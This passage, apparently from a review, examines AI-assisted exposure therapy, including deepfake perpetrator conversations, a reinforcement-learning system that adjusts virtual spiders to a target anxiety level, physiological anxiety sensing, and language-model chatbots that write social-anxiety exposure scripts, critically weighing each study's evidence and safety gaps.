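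*Deepfake perpetrator conversation for adults with sexual abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder* (ter Heide, Bicanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-day treatment that includes a preparatory session, the conversation and a debriefing. The team developed it drawing on interviews with 15 experts and patient representatives. During the preparation, patient and therapist agree on what the conversation should achieve. The therapist tries to be both truthful and helpful, and does not apologise on behalf of a perpetrator who would have been unlikely to apologise.

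Each patient serves as their own comparison. They choose the questionnaire items that trouble them most, such as a belief that they were to blame, and rate them every day. The researchers randomly assign each patient to 10, 15 or 20 days of ratings before the session, and the ratings continue for 10 days afterwards. If one patient's self-blame stayed level for 10 days and another's for 20, and both fell straight after the session, the passage of time would be a poor explanation.

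The design is less useful for testing whether the deepfake itself helps, because patients also get careful preparation, the attention of two therapists and a chance to say things they have never said. They might benefit as much from the empty-chair technique, in which a patient speaks to an absent person as if that person were sitting opposite.

The registration excludes only people who cannot see or hear the deepfake and people who cannot understand that it is one. It does not list suicide risk or severe dissociation as reasons for exclusion, although the therapists may well assess these anyway. By November 2026, ter Heide's team had finished the study but had not published the results.

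### Objections to deepfake confrontation

Hoek, Metselaar and colleagues (2024), in *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, argue that therapists should offer deepfake therapy only in research until there is better evidence that it works. They warn that searching for a photograph before the session may upset the patient, and that nobody should go near a perpetrator to get one. During the session, the patient may come to associate the therapist with the perpetrator.

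Van Minnen's team also worries that a victim could regain a misplaced trust in the real person. The man who had abused Jill still worked in her neighbourhood, and she had avoided his shop for years. After the session she went there and was no longer afraid, which was an important success. But the deepfake she had practised with admitted everything and praised her courage, and the real man might have done neither. The team recommends further guidance for patients who plan a real confrontation.

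The trauma therapist Janina Fisher told Psychotherapy Networker that this was "the worst idea I've heard in my 44 years in the field." Fisher opposes exposure therapy in any form and puts dropout from prolonged exposure at around 40%, about twice the pooled figure from Horton and colleagues. The Dutch patients had also already received trauma-focused treatment, so we could infer little about them from a high dropout rate among people starting exposure. Fisher's concern seems stronger for someone who tries a confrontation without prior treatment.

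Avatar therapy, a related treatment mainly for people who hear hostile voices, has been tested in larger trials. The patient creates a face for the voice, and the therapist speaks its words. In a 2024 British trial, patients who received avatar therapy in addition to their usual care were doing better at 16 weeks than those who didn't, but by 28 weeks the difference was no longer statistically significant. Two patients died, and an independent committee found that neither death was related to the treatment.

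The Danish psychologist Louise Birkedal Glenthøj uses a version of avatar therapy for eating disorders. Her team agrees on the avatar's lines with the patient in advance. If the patient needs comfort or coaching, the therapist switches from the avatar's voice to their own. Staff call the patient the next day to check that they are safe. Dutch and German trauma teams could easily add a similar call, which might detect some of the delayed reactions seen in Ulm.

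### Generating a memory with the patient present

Degenhard and Rietzler propose letting patients help make the scene. A patient could describe a hallway, see it, and say what was wrong with it. This could make scenes tailored to the individual affordable for people with complex PTSD. The process might also help them remember, as making the virtual bedroom did for Lydia. Degenhard and Rietzler argue for the idea but do not test it on patients.

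The most immediate danger is an unintended flashback. A patient may ask for a scene in a kitchen and get one with a belt hanging on the door. The generator has no record of what a belt means to this patient, who may not have mentioned it or may not remember it. If the flashback is too strong to handle, treatment may make the patient feel the helplessness of the original event again, which therapists call retraumatisation.

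Revising a generated image can make the dose harder to control, because the generator may change details the therapist wanted to keep. In the Ulm team's virtual rooms, the developer could dim a lamp and leave everything else as it was. An image generator given the same description with "darker" added may also move the door, change the wallpaper and add a person in the corner. The therapist then can't tell which change the patient is reacting to. Tools that regenerate only a selected part of an image reduce this risk, but the new part can still contain something unexpected.

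Generated pictures could also create false memories. A patient recounting an assault can say "I don't remember his face" and continue, but a picture of the man facing the viewer has to show a face, so the model will invent a plausible one. After seeing that face for several sessions, the patient may find it hard to separate from the memory. A realistic picture is a much stronger suggestion than the leading questions that therapists in prolonged exposure avoid.

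Degenhard and Rietzler therefore want the therapist to have full control over the exposure. Patients with complex PTSD may not know which details will trigger them, and a generator's output is uncertain, so someone who knows the patient has to control what they see. The later study in Ulm supports this, since Marc asked for rapid increases and was exhausted for days.

Full control would demand a lot of the therapist, who would have to inspect every picture before releasing it while also watching the patient for signs of dissociation. It also conflicts somewhat with the aim of involving the patient, who can hardly approve a picture without seeing it. The therapist could first describe the picture aloud, or show a rough sketch or a small, blurred version, to give the patient a chance to refuse. But a patient who reacts to a single detail may also react to the preview.

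### Live generation already in use

Some clinicians already use generated speech during sessions. In *AI and Augmented Reality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Javanbakht, who directs a trauma clinic at Wayne State University, describes an augmented reality system whose headset shows the patient digital people in the real room, with the therapist still visible. The university owns the patent, and Javanbakht notes that the technology has commercial potential.

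The therapist can use ready-made scenes, such as a grocery shop or a police briefing room, and add people gradually. A scene builder offers nearly 100 characters. The therapist controls their gestures and can type lines for an artificial voice to speak. The therapist can also specify who a character is and how it should behave, then have an AI model play that character in an unscripted conversation with the patient.

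One patient, a detective with PTSD from working in a sex crimes unit, began at a virtual party with two women chatting in a far corner. She needed 30 minutes before she could tolerate one more guest. She could not tolerate even one digital police officer in the room until the sixth session. She later had a basic conversation with an officer whose lines Javanbakht typed, and then spoke to a friendly officer run by AI. She eventually returned to work part-time.

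This order is sensible because Javanbakht added unpredictability only after the detective had coped with the same kind of character under a therapist's control. But her case is one clinician's account of a success and does not show how often AI characters behave badly. She was also practising ordinary encounters at work. An AI character playing the man who assaulted a patient would be far riskier, and Javanbakht does not describe this use.

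In June 2025, Javanbakht expected that within a year or two clinicians would describe a situation and AI would generate the whole scene. Hutchinson wanted to generate videos during sessions instead of between them, using the patient's eye movements, pupils and heart rate to guide changes, and aimed to automate the process fully by 2026. Newstalk ZB's *Facing fear*, from 2026, describes oVRcome's product as personalised exposure powered by generative AI, but that description would fit either the earlier process or an automated one. Neither Javanbakht nor Hutchinson reports generating pictures of a patient's own trauma while the patient watches.

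### Checking output before the patient sees it

The safest option is to prepare all the content beforehand. Javanbakht's ready-made scenes and the nine-second Dutch clip let a therapist see exactly what the patient will see, and show it again the next week. The content may still trigger the patient, but the therapist can then remove it and know that it won't return in a slightly different form. However, a therapist can't prepare content for a detail the patient first remembers during the session.

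Therapists can limit what may vary and still keep some of the flexibility. The Dutch method fixes the face and leaves the words to a therapist. In *Me2*, Frund, Zybinska and colleagues (2026) designed meetings with a deepfake of the user's childhood self, including control over its emotional expressions. DIZH's *Project closure VR and generative AI to promote self compassion* (2026), which appears to describe the same project, reports strong emotional responses and greater self-compassion. If the set of expressions is fixed, a designer can at least look at each one before anyone uses the system.

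Another possible limit is to generate only calming material. *AI-Generated Personalized Visualization of the Safe Place in Virtual Reality* (Griessenauer, Pfannerstill and Probst) compared generated pictures of a personal "safe place" with the usual exercise of imagining one. This use is lower-risk, but someone should still check the pictures, because the northern lights in the Ulm team's waiting area, presumably meant to be pleasant, distressed some patients.

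Limits on content do not guarantee a particular intensity. The evidence from 2025 consists of examples from clinicians and developers, with no error rates. In an exercise on calming an agitated person, Javanbakht asked an AI character to become more agitated, without specifying how much. It began yelling and demanding that he leave the room. That response may have suited a firefighter in training, but it could have been far too much for a patient who had barely managed the previous step.

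Mild emotion seems to be hard for video models too. Hutchinson admitted that they could not yet convincingly show a boss who is subtly disappointed. For a patient with social anxiety, that scene belongs near the bottom of the hierarchy, while a shouting boss belongs near the top. If a model can reliably produce only the shouting boss, the patient has no easier steps to start with. Video models have improved quickly, so this weakness may not last, but a clinician would still need to test whether a scene requested at a distress rating of 40 feels like a 40 to the patient.

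A developer could add a classifier, a program that rates each scene and blocks any that seem too intense. Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator makes 1,000 scenes, of which 50 are much too strong, and the classifier blocks 90% of those and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It lets through 5 scenes that are much too strong and 855 acceptable ones, so the risk per scene falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 172. But a patient who sees 100 scenes over a course of treatment would still have about a 44% chance of seeing at least one that is much too strong.

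That calculation assumes the errors are spread at random, but they probably would not be. A classifier trained on most people's reactions could recognise blood or screaming and still let through every picture of a wooden chest. Natalie's risk would then be much higher than the average suggests, and most patients' risk would be lower. Her therapist could add her known triggers to a blocklist, but that would miss any they had not yet discovered. A classifier is therefore more useful for removing obvious mistakes than for choosing the dose.

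A delay lets the therapist check what the classifier can't. A few seconds on a separate screen might be enough for a still picture, but video takes much longer. Most of the models Hutchinson described could make clips of only about eight seconds, so a 20-minute exposure would need 150 new clips. The therapist could not preview them all while attending to the patient. oVRcome avoids this by extending and stabilising scenes before the session.

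*Developing immersive virtual exposures for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a trial protocol, describes a plan to randomly assign 45 adults to generated virtual reality scenes related to their fears, neutral virtual reality scenes, or fear-related material on a wide screen. Before any exposures, each person attends a separate session in which researchers use generative AI to adjust the material to that person. Two therapist-led sessions then come before and after five days of exposures without therapist guidance. The researchers will record distress, heart rate, skin conductance and whether people keep to the programme. No results are available yet, but this arrangement gives patients a say in the pictures and lets staff discover a badly chosen one before the patient has to face it without a therapist.

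## A system that adjusts virtual spiders to a target level of anxiety

Therapists who use generated scenes still decide when to make a scene harder. Three computer scientists at the University of Alberta built a system that makes this decision automatically. It measures how a person's skin reacts to a virtual spider, compares the reaction with a target, and changes the spider to bring the reaction closer to the target. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A thermostat works the same way, measuring a room's temperature and switching the heating on or off.

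*Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) describes the system and a study with 22 people. A longer paper, *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024), gives more detail on how the system works. It was meant to spare therapists from picking each spider by hand. A therapist would set a level of anxiety, and the software would look for a spider that produced it.

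### How the software picks the next spider

The researchers took the spider's six attributes from a survey of 194 people who feared spiders:

| Attribute | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of moving | Standing | Walking | Jumping |
| Amount of movement | Slight | Moderate | Excessive |
| Distance | Far away | In between | Very close |
| Size | Small | Medium | Large |
| Hair | None | (no middle setting) | Hairy |
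| Colour | Grey | Red | Black |

Five of the spider's attributes have three settings and one has two, which makes 486 possible spiders. A session starts with the mildest spider. Every 20 seconds, the software changes one attribute by one step, for example from walking to jumping.

To estimate anxiety, the software converts skin conductance into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 corresponds to the person's lowest reading in a relaxing virtual landscape, and a score of 10 corresponds to 20 microsiemens, which the researchers assumed to be the maximum for everyone. If someone's lowest reading is 2 microsiemens, a reading of 11 is halfway between the two and scores 5.

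The assumed maximum could be too high. If that person's skin conductance never rose above 9 microsiemens, they would score no more than about 4 however frightened they were, and software with a target of 7 would keep searching for a more frightening spider. The researchers could have estimated each person's real maximum by startling them, but they wanted to avoid the extra distress.

The software then calculates a reward, a number that is highest when the score matches the target. The formula comes from *Arachnophobia Exposure Therapy using Experience-driven Procedural Content Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2021), which tested an early version on simulated people. For a target of 7 and an anxiety score of *x*, it works out as:

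reward = (2e^(−(*x* − 7)²/50) − 1.375) / 0.625

| Anxiety score | Reward when the target is 7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.47 |

Overshooting to 10 earns the same reward as falling short at 4. Most clinicians would rather an unsupervised program fall short than overshoot, and a designer could arrange this by giving lower rewards to scores above the target.

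The software learns from the rewards by Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through trial and error. It keeps a table with a value for every change it could make to every spider. The value estimates how much reward that change will bring, both immediately and later on. After each change, the software updates the table:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value available next − old value)

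In an example from the 2024 paper, a small red spider walks around at a medium distance and the person's anxiety score is 4. The software makes the spider move more, and the score rises to 6, which earns a reward of 0.94 (the paper prints 0.93). Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old value of that change was 0.20, the best value available next is 0.40, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. The part in brackets is then 0.94 + 0.36 − 0.20 = 1.10, and the new value is 0.20 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.75. The next time this spider appears, the software is more likely to make it move more. In the paper's example, the software then makes the spider jump, and the score reaches 7.

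The software normally picks the change with the highest value, but one time in 20 it picks at random, so that it tries changes it would otherwise never make. A session has about 14 changes, so about half of sessions should include at least one random pick. For someone already above the target, a random pick could bring the spider closer, though only by one step.

### The test with 22 people

The researchers had no training as therapists, so they screened out people with a spider phobia. The 22 participants, aged 18 to 35, rated their fear of spiders near the middle of a seven-point scale. Each spent two minutes in the relaxing landscape, then 280 seconds with a spider. The target anxiety level was 3 for the first half of that time and 7 for the second. After another rest, they met a second spider, controlled by a different program. One of the two programs used the same fixed rules for everyone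 to choose which attributes to change when anxiety was too low or too high. Half the participants had that program first.

Participants could also change a SUDS rating in the headset whenever they liked. The researchers treated targets of 3 and 7 as equivalent to SUDS ratings of 30 and 70. They reported mean squared errors, which are hard to interpret because they are in squared points. Their square roots give the size of a typical miss:

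| Measure and target | Learning system | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|
| SUDS (0 to 100), target 30 | 19 points | 17 points |
| SUDS (0 to 100), target 70 | 30 points | 39 points |
| Skin conductance score (0 to 10), target 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Skin conductance score (0 to 10), target 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the plain average miss was probably a little smaller. The two systems did not differ significantly at the lower target, but the learning system was clearly more accurate at the higher one. A miss of 30 points is still large, though. It equals the gap in the veteran's hierarchy between parking well away from roadside rubbish and parking right beside it.

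Most of the error at the higher target seems to have come from too little anxiety. The average SUDS rating should have risen by 40 points between the two halves, but it rose by 22 with the learning system and 15 with the rules. The software had little time to raise it further, because going from the mildest spider to the most extreme takes at least 11 changes and each half of the session allowed only about seven.

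The 2021 simulations had already suggested that this would be too few spiders. From the mildest starting point, two versions of the software needed an average of 29 and 33 spiders to reach a high target in successful attempts. At 20 seconds per spider, that is about ten minutes, but the participants had 140 seconds. The faster version succeeded in 53% of attempts and the slower one in 90%. Random changes took about 40 spiders and succeeded 82% of the time, so learning helped only moderately in the simulations.

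The learning system's advantage was greatest on skin conductance. All 22 participants had significantly higher readings in the second half with the learning system, compared with 16 with the rules. On SUDS, the figures were 19 and 16, not a significant difference. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues suggest that the measures differed because people find it hard to report their own feelings. Another explanation is that the software was trying to control skin conductance itself. Excitement also raises skin conductance, and 17 participants called the learning system's spider more exciting. The SUDS ratings are therefore the fairer test. Still, 19 participants found the learning system more stressful, so it evidently caused some real distress.

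The rule-based program may also have been a weak baseline. Its original designers let it change several attributes at once, but for safety the Alberta researchers limited it to one, picked at random from those the rules selected. As written, the thresholds in the 2024 paper would also prevent it from ever producing a large or very close spider when the target was 7.

The researchers also wanted to show that people fear different spiders. They took the spider that produced each person's highest reading and sorted these spiders into eight groups. People reacted most to spiders from their own group, but this was bound to happen because the researchers had assigned people to groups by their strongest reaction. Each person saw at most about 30 of the 486 spiders. People probably do differ in this way, as patients with complex PTSD did in Ulm, but this analysis adds little evidence for it.

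### Stopping at maximum anxiety

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues recognised that an automated system might cause unintended distress or retraumatise someone. They limited each change to one step and programmed the system to stop if a participant reached maximum anxiety. The 2024 paper gives 8 as the highest skin conductance score anyone reached, although one table contains a 9. If the stop rule used the same scale, nobody triggered it and the study did not test whether it works.

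Stopping at a score of 10 is very late, and some people could never reach it. The person whose skin conductance peaked at 9 microsiemens could panic at a score of 4, while someone else could stay at a score of 9 for several minutes without ending the session. The rule also could not detect reactions that began days later, as some did in Ulm.

The software could respond wrongly to dissociation. If a patient goes blank and their skin conductance falls, their score drops below the target, so the software gets a better reward for making the spider more frightening. The stop rule would not help, because it responds only to high scores. A therapist who saw the patient staring past the spider would stop and ask whether the patient could hear them.

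Adding a lower limit would not solve this, because dissociation does not reliably come with low arousal. Some patients would dissociate while their readings stayed normal, and others would set off the alarm just by calming down. *Rapid emotional processing in relation to trauma-related symptoms* measured heart rate in people with PTSD while they viewed pleasant, neutral and unpleasant material. Heart rate was higher in people with more severe PTSD, but it was not significantly associated with shutdown dissociation, in which a person becomes numb or unresponsive.

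A better check would be for the software to ask the patient for a rating at set times, as therapists do in prolonged exposure, and pause the scene if the patient doesn't answer. In the spider study, the SUDS scale was always visible, but participants did not have to use it. A rating that stays at 40 for three minutes may come from someone whose distress is steady or from someone who has forgotten the scale is there. Scheduled prompts would still not detect people who answer automatically while dissociating.

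The stop rule can also end an exposure too early, as stopping at 80 did in the food court. More basically, aiming for a level of anxiety may not help, since neither the strength of fear nor its decline reliably predicts who recovers. A patient held at exactly 7 for half an hour might gain no more than one whose anxiety varied between 4 and 9. And if the spider backs away whenever fear rises, a patient could wrongly conclude that it was safe only because it backed away. The study didn't measure treatment outcomes, so these questions remain open.

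### Why trial and error is harder with text and video

Showing someone all 486 spiders for 20 seconds each would take 2 hours and 42 minutes. A street scene with 20 attributes, such as crowd size and the brightness of the lights, and three settings for each would have about 3.5 billion possible versions. Showing them all at the same rate would take more than 2,200 years. Free text and video have no fixed list of attributes.

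A learning program doesn't need to try every scene, because more advanced methods can estimate the effect of a new scene from similar ones. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues expect these methods to help in more complex settings. But the estimates depend on how the program measures similarity, and adding a belt to a kitchen scene may have no effect on most people but a large effect on one patient. A program trained on data from thousands of other users could predict the average reaction well and still be badly wrong about that patient.

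The spider system also benefits from small, known steps. Its designers can inspect all 486 spiders in advance, including the most extreme. When the software goes back a step, it restores the previous spider exactly. A language model asked for a slightly less frightening version of a story may remove the knife but add a child, which could make the story more frightening. The developer cannot list the worst possible outputs beforehand, so a random choice made in order to learn could go much further than one step.

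The software can misidentify what frightened someone because it attributes each reaction to the spider on screen at the time. If a jump frightens a person only after 40 seconds, the spider has changed twice more by then, and the software may attribute the fear to its colour. The same problem can arise in a story, where a sentence may become upsetting only when a later one reveals what it meant. The software also has to keep relearning how the person reacts, because exposure is meant to make spiders less frightening.

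A designer could keep trial and error manageable by letting the software adjust only a few settings of a generated scene, such as distance and volume, and by saving each version so that it can be shown again unchanged.

### What heart rate and skin conductance reveal

Closed-loop control depends on accurate measurement. *Regression-Based Approach to Anxiety Estimation of Spider Phobics During Behavioural Avoidance Tasks* (Grensing, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely a wristband could follow anxiety in people with a spider phobia. Participants approached a real or virtual spider, or wound it towards themselves with a crank, and rated their anxiety along the way. The wristband recorded heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature, and 23 people provided usable data.

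During the tasks, the best model using only these signals had a typical error of about a third of each person's range of ratings. For someone whose ratings ran from 10 to 90, that is about 27 points. Adding the current task as an input reduced this to about 22 points. The main reported error is lower, at 0.197 of the range, but it includes the rest periods, when anxiety was close to zero and easy to predict.

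Grensing and colleagues also report a mean absolute error of 0.041, but this is probably a mislabelled mean squared error, because it is close to the square of 0.197 and almost every result in their table shows the same relationship. They also scaled each person's data using the lowest and highest values from the whole session, which a live system would not know at the start, when a mistake in the dose might matter most.

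Other studies sort anxiety into a few levels instead of estimating a rating. According to Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws, one system that combined brain waves and heart activity correctly identified the intensity of people's fear of heights 58% of the time. The same group reached 86% accuracy for three levels of fear using brain waves alone. A third system, tested on 20 people, used blood flow to separate anxious from calm states with 96% accuracy. Detecting anxiety alone is not much help in exposure therapy, though, because the therapist already expects the patient to be anxious and needs to know whether they can bear more.

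Research summarised in *Apples and oranges* found that people with PTSD had stronger bodily reactions to reminders of trauma than healthy people, including in skin conductance and heart rate. Researchers could use these measures to tell the two groups apart even when participants tried to disguise their reactions. Tracking one person's distress from minute to minute is harder, partly because skin conductance varies so much between people, as Degenhard and colleagues found with their virtual crowds.

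Reported distress and bodily arousal often part ways:

- Howell, Myers and Mellman (2018), in *Subjective, physiological activation and habituation, and response to written trauma narrative exposure*, had 29 people with PTSD write about their trauma in four sessions. Their reported distress fell across the sessions, but their physiological arousal did not.
- In *Constant installation of present orientation and safety (CIPOS)*, a test of a very short treatment, distress ratings fell only in the treated group, while skin conductance fell in the untreated group too.
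- *The Prospective Influence of Trait Alexithymia on Intrusive Memories* compared people who have trouble identifying their own emotions with people who don't. A film made both groups more anxious by their own account, but heart rate rose significantly only in those who could identify their emotions easily.

A system that relied on arousal would have treated Howell's participants as if they were making no progress. In the film study, it would have missed much of the distress in one group. Neither ratings nor arousal is reliable in every case, so when they disagree, it is best to ask the person what is happening.

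### Combatants who reacted the other way

*Comprehensive Assessment of Combatants' Psychological and Psychophysiological State in Exposure Therapy* (Kasimova, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 31 Russian men who had fought in combat, 10 of whom had PTSD, were shown virtual battles with a calm scene in between. The researchers estimated each man's strain from variation in the time between his heartbeats.

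Some men were more strained during combat and recovered in the calm scene, as a designer would expect. Others showed no clear change. A third group showed fewer signs of strain during combat and more in the calm scene. Kasimova and colleagues suggest that silence can itself be a trigger for a soldier who has learned to distrust it. In some men, strain appeared only after a combat scene had ended, so software that adjusted the scene on screen would have wrongly attributed the strain to the calm scene.

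A rule that switched to the calm scene in response to strain would have made things worse for the third group. Q-learning could do better because it isn't programmed with an assumption about which scene is harder. With enough attempts, it could learn that a particular man finds quiet stressful. But it would then offer him combat to relax him, and a therapist would want to understand why he reacts this way before doing that.

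The finding is preliminary. Kasimova and colleagues do not report how many men reacted in each way, and some patients did not react consistently. The formulas for strain came from work with astronauts, athletes and other healthy people, so a lower score during battle may reflect intense concentration, for example, rather than comfort.

### Voice, face and text

Voice might help a system that has no sensor on the skin. In a study of social anxiety that Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws review, a model combined vocal features with bodily signals and information about the session. Given one person with severe social phobia and one without, it would rank them correctly about 85% of the time, which was better than models that used only one kind of data. But it identified people with severe symptoms rather than moments of severe distress, and nobody had yet tested it on patients from elsewhere.

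Evidence from the face is even more limited. *Psychophysiological characteristics of pediatric posttraumatic stress disorder during script-driven traumatic imagery* compared children and adolescents who had PTSD with healthy controls. The muscle that draws the eyebrows together reacted more strongly in those with PTSD, but heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Researchers recorded the muscle's electrical activity directly, so a camera might not detect the same reaction, and a virtual reality headset covers that part of the face.

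Video analysis also tends to be less accurate outside the laboratory. *The application of AI-driven digital phenotyping and interventions in neuropsychiatric disorders* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for analysing behaviour that was 91% accurate on its controlled training footage and 69% accurate on smartphone footage. That model did not measure distress, but a webcam system that did would have to work with the same bad lighting and odd angles. The same expression can also have different causes, since people frown both when frightened and when trying to read small print.

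A chatbot often has only text from which to judge distress. People can type calmly while they are shaking, or write "I'm dying" because something is funny. A system that controls dose would also need to judge whether someone's distress has risen from 50 to 70, which is a different task from recognising a crisis in chat messages.

### Therapists and patients missing from the research

The spider researchers planned to involve therapists in later work, from the design stage onward. Many other researchers have also left therapists until later. Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws reviewed 23 studies of AI in virtual reality exposure therapy, published up to November 2025, of which 16 used machine learning to predict or classify patients' responses. Therapists or patients helped to develop or test the system in only 5 of the 11 better-quality machine learning studies, and in none of the 5 with a high risk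 of bias. They were involved in nearly all of the other 7 studies, which covered conversational characters and systems with explicit rules.

Researchers who did not involve clinicians or patients tended to aim for systems that needed less human intervention. Most of the machine learning studies also did not explain how exposure works. This may be why so many systems try to measure fear and so few consider what the patient expects to happen. None of the 23 studies compared AI-assisted exposure with ordinary virtual reality exposure, so they cannot show that the AI improves treatment.

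Another review, *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Virtual Reality in Mental Health Care* (Alhuwaydi, 2026), covers 18 studies of a wider range of conditions and finds similar weaknesses. Most of the studies were small and concerned with prediction or feasibility, and few reported on safety. This gap is serious for systems that cause distress deliberately, because a study can show that a model classifies anxiety accurately without recording whether anyone felt worse the next day.

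Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws's review also includes a system that Heyse and colleagues worked on with three patients and two psychotherapists. The software asks what the patient expects to happen, compares this with what did happen, and suggests the next scene to the therapist, who can reject the suggestion. This comes closer to testing a patient's predictions than the spider system does. The suggestions often resembled experienced therapists' choices, but sometimes they were very different. Heyse and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully automate exposure therapy, and wanted the software to learn from the therapists' choices.

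## Language models that write exposure scripts for use at home

In prolonged exposure, patients take home a recording of an account they have already given to a therapist. Researchers have tried having a language model write the script instead, mostly for social anxiety. They have been much more cautious with traumatic memories.

### From a conversation to a recording

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot called ImaginalExpoBot in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*. The chatbot is meant for people who struggle with the usual homework of writing a detailed script about a feared situation and listening to a recording of it every day. Some people can't make the script vivid enough, and others lose interest without help.

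The user first picks one of eight situations: a party, a job interview, a confrontation, public speaking, an audition, asking someone out, meeting a new roommate, or mentoring students as a teaching assistant. The chatbot asks whether the user has been in this situation before and where the scene takes place. It then asks what they see, hear and smell, how other people behave, and what they think and feel. After about 10 to 15 exchanges, the model turns the answers into a second-person, present-tense script, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud.

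In the paper's example, someone who doesn't usually talk much describes a party at a friend's house. In the script, they step into a bright, crowded living room with their heart pounding slightly. The recording lasts 51 seconds, a much smaller dose than 45 minutes of recounting, though the user can replay it.

The model's output can vary only while it writes the script. After that, the recording stays the same, and a therapist or the user could check the text before listening to the recording.

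Five mental health professionals helped design the tool and later tried it in one-hour video calls. Then 19 people aged 18 to 23 used it on their own for two weeks. They completed 88 exercises, or between four and five each on average, most often about parties, job interviews and new roommates. One participant said it helped them avoid "catastrophizing" before they met a new roommate, and another felt better prepared for an interview. A third participant complained that it "just regurgitated what I said to it."

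These are impressions, because Wang and colleagues had no control group and did not report anxiety scores from the end of the two weeks. They also did not report how often people listened to their recordings, although repeated listening is the main part of the homework.

Many of the participants were probably not very anxious at the start. They averaged 20.33 out of 68 on a social anxiety questionnaire, where scores up to 20 indicate no social anxiety and scores from 21 to 30 indicate mild social anxiety. Nineteen whole-number scores cannot average 20.33, but 21 can, so the average may include some people who did not finish the study.

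### Safeguards and missing controls

Wang and colleagues excluded anyone with a severe score for social anxiety, general anxiety or depression. They told participants that the tool was not a substitute for therapy and explained where to find help. Licensed therapists were available to anyone who became more anxious.

Excluding people with severe scores is sensible, but it could miss people at risk of suicide. One of the depression questionnaire's nine items asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, so someone could report such thoughts nearly every day and still have a total score in the lowest range. Wang and colleagues describe no separate rule for that item.

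The professionals also advised that scripts should emphasise everyday details over catastrophic outcomes. This limits how upsetting an unsupervised script is likely to be, but the script can also leave out what the person fears. Someone afraid of going blank in an interview while the panel laughs may get a script about the waiting room and the smell of coffee, and could stay under-engaged even if they listened to it every day.

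Most of a therapist's other controls were missing. Users did not rank the eight situations by expected distress, and they could start with any of them. Wang and colleagues do not describe a set length for an exposure, a stopping rule, or a discussion afterwards of what the user had learned. Users gave feedback only in a survey at the end.

### Whether anxiety stayed within the window

Wang and colleagues state that the scenarios stayed within the window of tolerance. Their evidence is a prediction about users by one of the five professionals, who had helped design the tool. This professional expected that a recording might cause "a small spike in their anxiety" but that it would stay within a beneficial range. Wang and colleagues write that participants also noticed this benefit, but quote none of them saying so.

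They report no distress ratings from before, during or after listening. They also don't say whether anyone contacted the on-call therapists, which would at least have been a rough sign of trouble.

The claim could still be true, since a short recording about a party is unlikely to overwhelm someone with mild anxiety. But the recording may equally have caused too little anxiety to be useful. SUDS ratings before, after and at the worst moment of each recording would have given some idea of which happened.

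Wang and colleagues also say the tool adjusts a scene's intensity to what the user types. The model writes each script from the user's answers, but the paper describes no step that uses the user's reaction to one recording to change the next. The professionals complained that the tool did not build on earlier conversations. A user who found a party scene unbearable on Monday could therefore get an equally intense one on Tuesday, unless they mentioned their reaction. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could respond to signs of anxiety as they occur.

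### Moving up after two completed scenes

VChatter, a Chinese system (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024), has a rule for raising the dose. It uses GPT-4 to run two kinds of chatbot. One plays a therapist, "Miss Tree", who asks what the user is afraid of and plans one scene a day. The others play the people in the scene, with voices and animated faces. The user pastes the therapist's plan into a text box and can edit it if the task seems too hard.

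The prompt for the therapist chatbot sets three levels of scene: mild, moderate and severe. The user must complete two scenes at one level before moving to the next. A mild scene might involve ordering food from a waiter of the opposite sex. In a moderate one, the user has to get forgotten homework back to a lazy friend who doesn't want to make the long trip to school for it. Severe scenes have two characters at once, as in a game of truth or dare.

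| Control | ImaginalExpoBot | VChatter |
|---|---|---|
| People excluded | Those with severe anxiety or depression scores | Those with social anxiety scores below a cut-off |
| Order of scenes | The user's choice | Two mild, two moderate, two severe |
| Distress ratings during exposure | None reported | None reported |
| Distress level for stopping | None described | None described |
| Discussion afterwards | None described | With the therapist chatbot, after each scene |
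| Human therapist on call | Yes | None described |

Using completion as the criterion has some merit, because distress need not fall during an exposure, and a rule that required calm could keep some people at the mild level unnecessarily. Someone convinced that they won't be able to speak to a waiter learns something by ordering a meal, even if they are nervous throughout.

Completing a scene may show little if the character made it easy. Zhang and colleagues designed the characters to use gentle words even when playing someone irritable, and to keep the conversation going when the user got stuck. One participant found the characters in the severe scenes too gentle to be realistic. A user who is afraid of rejection could complete all six scenes without a character rejecting them.

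Users may also rely on safety behaviours to get through a scene. One participant liked being able to reply slowly without annoying anyone, which is rarely possible with a real waiter. Another found it useful to think of strangers as robots, as the therapist chatbot had advised, but a therapist would probably want to see whether the person could manage without doing so.

Because the model's memory is limited, Zhang and colleagues did not give the therapist chatbot the scene's transcript, so it has only the user's report of what happened. It asks about difficulties, and its instructions are to adjust a scene that the user failed to complete. But the instructions set no limit on how distressed a user can be and still move up, so someone who finished two scenes in a state of dread qualifies just as someone who found them easy does.

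The levels may be wrong for a particular user because the model sets what counts as moderate. One of the prompt's examples of a moderate scene is asking a friend to repay money, which some people would rate at 30 and others at 90.

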